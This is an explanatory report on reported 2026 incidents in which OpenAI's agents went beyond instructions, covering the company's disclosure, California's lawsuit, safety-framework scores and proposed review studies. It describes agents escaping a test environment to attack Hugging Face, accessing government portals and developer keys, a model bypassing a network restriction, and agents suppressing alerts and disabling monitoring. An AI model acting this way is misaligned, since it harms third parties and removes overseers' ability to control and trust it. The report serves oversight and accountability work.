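On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. It paused training of its latest models within hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). One agent had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online, and others had found developer keys for Department of Education data. Neither agency found any leak of non-public information or harm to its systems. Five days before the pause, a model in training had got past a network restriction, which was arguably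 more worrying.

A review of past activity therefore helped uncover the summer's incidents, but it was part of the response to the Hugging Face incident and not a routine check.

Outsiders pressed OpenAI throughout this period. The Iowa Attorney General's Office described a coalition of states that considered the company an imminent risk to their residents. California opened a formal investigation in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Public statements don't show how much this pressure affected the pauses. It probably affected disclosure more, since OpenAI published its framework for disclosing misalignment 12 days after independent researchers revealed the wiki incident.

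### Did the changes help?

One encouraging sign is that OpenAI may be detecting incidents faster. It took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, but its software flagged the September breakout in about 15 minutes. Two incidents are too few to establish a trend, and they were quite different. If the improvement is real, it came from continuous monitoring rather than scheduled meetings.

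The August pause did not prevent the September breakout, which came just over three weeks after the largest training run restarted. The monitoring may also be unreliable. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has cited an OpenAI report from early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents can switch off the monitoring software, a 15-minute response to the incidents it catches is less reassuring.

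### What existing checks missed

OpenAI was monitoring some of its models before July. It says it focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest because they gave capable models access to tools and sensitive systems. It did not monitor every training run or every use of a model with tools, and it was not monitoring the cyber evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack.

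Ranking the work by risk was sensible, but the ranking was wrong, and checking the same places weekly instead of monthly would not have helped. A weekly review could have caught the mistake only if someone had asked what the monitors did not cover.

Other developers have had similar trouble with disclosure. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and its competitors often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

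### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance. Neither claim comes directly under SB 53. No court has ruled on the allegations.

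| Subject | What OpenAI has acknowledged | What California alleges | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Its agents escaped a test environment and carried out the attack | The attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight | Every major AI developer has identified the same challenge, and OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards |
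| Other incidents | Several more cases, including access to Australia's Medicare portal | OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | No other incident it has identified was as severe |
| Public statements | It needs to be more open about misbehaving agents | It misled the public about how safely it tests models | It has published a technical report and an independent one |
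| The investigation | It has received a subpoena | It obstructed the state's inquiries | It has briefed the attorney general's office several times |

The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state, and IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office thinks the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them.

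The two sides also disagree about severity. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reports that the state cites the Australian case in response to OpenAI's claim. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data there, while the Australian authorities said nobody's personal data was involved. These statements could both be true, since non-public data isn't necessarily personal.

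California's complaint against OpenAI describes the company's replies to the state's subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. This wording comes third-hand from The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which took it from the news site CyberScoop. Prosecutors write complaints to persuade a judge, so this description alone doesn't establish what OpenAI handed over.

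California wants a court to order OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties could reach $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, but the order would probably matter more than the fines.

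The lawsuit may also produce better evidence about the company's reviews. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, could give a fuller account of what happened. Minutes of internal meetings might show who knew about each incident and when. A settlement before trial could keep the minutes private.

Some of the 80 cases may also appear in OpenAI's confidential summaries under SB 53, which the public can't see.

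### How well companies keep their promises

In 2024, AI companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 companies had done so and six others that had made the promise had not. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether a company follows its framework than whether it has published one.

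Outsiders can see a few cases where companies broke or weakened their promises. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results, although it had committed to sharing such results in its framework. Grok 4's cyber abilities also exceeded specific capability limits in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published in August, left those limits out. The draft wasn't a binding promise, but removing limits that its model had just exceeded makes xAI harder to trust.

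Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI also scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results. They scored vague wording such as "we may consider" lower than a firm commitment.

The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A framework combining the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting provisions that others already use.

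The results on oversight are the most relevant to internal reviews:

- Anthropic scored 49% for governance, OpenAI 35%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. The median was 20%.
- Seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI, scored zero for internal audit.
- OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee but 50% for its ability to challenge management, partly because leadership can decide without it.
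- All 12 companies scored zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.
- Seven scored 10% or less for saying how often they would test their models. Anthropic scored 100%, because it specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy its scores were based on, so some of them are out of date. SaferAI had also helped another company in the study, G42, write its framework, and G42 came third overall and second for governance. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's help and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether any scores are too high.

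The newest broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts could each weight the indicators as they saw fit. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C, and three companies failed. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−.

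The two studies are not fully independent, because the index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks. They still rank some companies differently. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study but finished well behind it in the index, which also covers research, testing and past incidents.

The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. OpenAI has since paused training twice, so a company can evidently do more than it promises, at least just after a very public accident.

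### Why a good score is not a safety outcome

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the index on 7 July. The experts had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad tests and work with outside testers. Four days later, agents in one of OpenAI's tests attacked Hugging Face.

This doesn't make the ranking wrong. OpenAI's grade was only a C+, and the experts were mainly judging whether it tested models for dangerous abilities, not whether it could contain them during the tests. The index also recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before using a model widely. But a reader who saw only the ranking would have learned little about the risk that mattered that week.

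Both studies also depend on what companies say. The Future of Life Institute can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. Stelling and colleagues assess whether a framework contains a commitment, but not how good the commitment is. A company could score well even if its limit on dangerous capabilities were far too high, or if the auditor it hired lacked the skill or independence to find problems.

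Low scores can also mislead, because a company may have careful internal practices that its lawyers prefer not to publish. And a company with weaker models can make ambitious promises it will rarely have to keep.

Comparing companies' scores with their later incidents could easily give the wrong answer, because companies differ in how many of their incidents they find and publish. With only a dozen companies, a single secretive one could reverse the result.

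### Objections to regular reviews and reports

Some critics expect regular reviews to become a formality, which is a reasonable fear given how little changed when Ontario made surgical checklists compulsory. A company can test for this by planting harmless problems, such as a false log entry that shows an agent opening a forbidden file. If it planted 12 in a quarter and reviewers noticed half of all problems, they would find two or fewer of them only about 2% of the time. A result that poor would be strong evidence that people were attending the meetings without examining much. The planted problems would have to look like real ones, and somebody outside the review would need to keep the list.

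Staff may also write less down if a court or regulator could read it later. California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives them a reason to worry, because Bonta uses the company's own incident count and report on disabled monitoring against it. An engineer who has followed the case might well leave "we don't understand this behaviour" out of the minutes.

Saying little is risky too, since the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. A fixed form helps somewhat, because leaving out a required figure is harder than leaving out an awkward opinion. The law could also protect honest reporting. NASA collects confidential safety reports from American pilots, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. A similar rule for AI could protect staff who report a problem promptly without protecting a company that ignores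 them.

Any published measure can also become a target. If managers want fewer alerts, a team can make its monitor less sensitive. Agents could also lower the count if they can suppress alerts. A company can make this harder by also reporting a measure that gets worse when someone cheats, such as the number of problems an outsider finds in a random sample of activity with no alerts. Fewer alerts would be good news only if the random sample also contained fewer problems. The outsider would need to choose the sample from logs that agents can't alter.

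The objection about lost research time is partly correct. Suppose a weekly review takes eight people two hours each and an analyst two days, and the monthly report takes one person a week. Together they take about 41 hours a week, or one full-time job. For a company with ten safety researchers, that equals a tenth of their time.

Accidents also take up researchers' time. OpenAI said that securing its research environments after the attack had caused great cost and delay, and many workloads were still paused on 18 August. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, but that work was delayed too. A company could also avoid losing most of the time that researchers spend on reviews and reports by hiring an extra person to prepare them.

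The hardest objection to answer is that a rise in reported incidents may only reflect better detection, as it can in hospitals. A method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake could help here. Two groups would search the same logs separately. If the first finds *a* incidents, the second finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*.

Suppose a company's monitor finds 40 incidents in one quarter, an outside team finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The monitor caught two-thirds of the outside team's incidents, so if it caught the same share of all incidents, the total is 60. In the next quarter, the monitor finds 54, the outside team finds 40, and 36 appear on both lists. The estimated total is still 60. Reported incidents have risen by 35%, but only because the monitor now catches 90% of all incidents. This method assumes that the two searches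 are independent. If an agent can hide some incidents from both, the estimate will be too low.

Nobody has published such an estimate for OpenAI's 80 cases. No other developer is known to have given a comparable count, so it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI is more dangerous than a competitor that has never released one.

### A study that could answer the question

Counting serious incidents across whole companies would take far too long, because there are so few companies. Researchers could learn more by introducing weekly reviews gradually across the teams of one large developer.

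Suppose the developer has 24 research teams and none of them holds weekly reviews. The researchers divide the teams at random into four groups of six and run the study for eight months. The first group starts weekly reviews after one month, and the others start after three, five and seven. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. From the second month to the seventh, some teams hold reviews while others don't, so the researchers can separate the effect of the reviews from that of a new model that every team receives at once. Managers might accept this design more readily than one that denied reviews to half the teams throughout.

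The main outcome would be detection delay, but real incidents could give a misleading average. If a new review uncovered a problem that began four months earlier, the average delay would rise even though finding the problem was a success. Problems that nobody found would not count. Planted problems solve both difficulties because the researchers know exactly when each one began.

If the researchers planted one problem per team per month, they would have 192, half in teams that were holding reviews at the time. Suppose teams without reviews find 30% within a week and teams with reviews find 50%. By a standard calculation, the study would need a little over 90 planted problems in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, so 96 would be just enough. In practice it would need more, because results from the same team tend to be similar.

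The second outcome would be repeat incidents, in which the same safeguard fails in the same way within 60 days of someone declaring it fixed. Outside assessors would search every team's logs for these without knowing which teams held reviews. But repeats would be rare. If each team had a real incident every two months and a fifth of those incidents recurred, the researchers would expect about ten repeats without reviews. Even if reviews halved that number, the difference could easily be luck, so several developers would have to run the same study and combine their results.

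When a review finds a dangerous weakness, the company has to warn every team immediately, including those that have not started reviews. The warning would help those teams too, so comparing them with teams that have started reviews would understate how effective the reviews are. But the company could not justify withholding the warning for the sake of the study.

The monthly external report is harder to test because it normally covers the whole company. Researchers could give an outside body detailed reports on a random half of the teams each month and tell those teams beforehand. If teams repaired failed safeguards faster in the months they were reported on, the report would be part of the reason. The researchers would also have to check whether repairs slowed in the other teams, since staff might be fixing the same number of problems in a different order.
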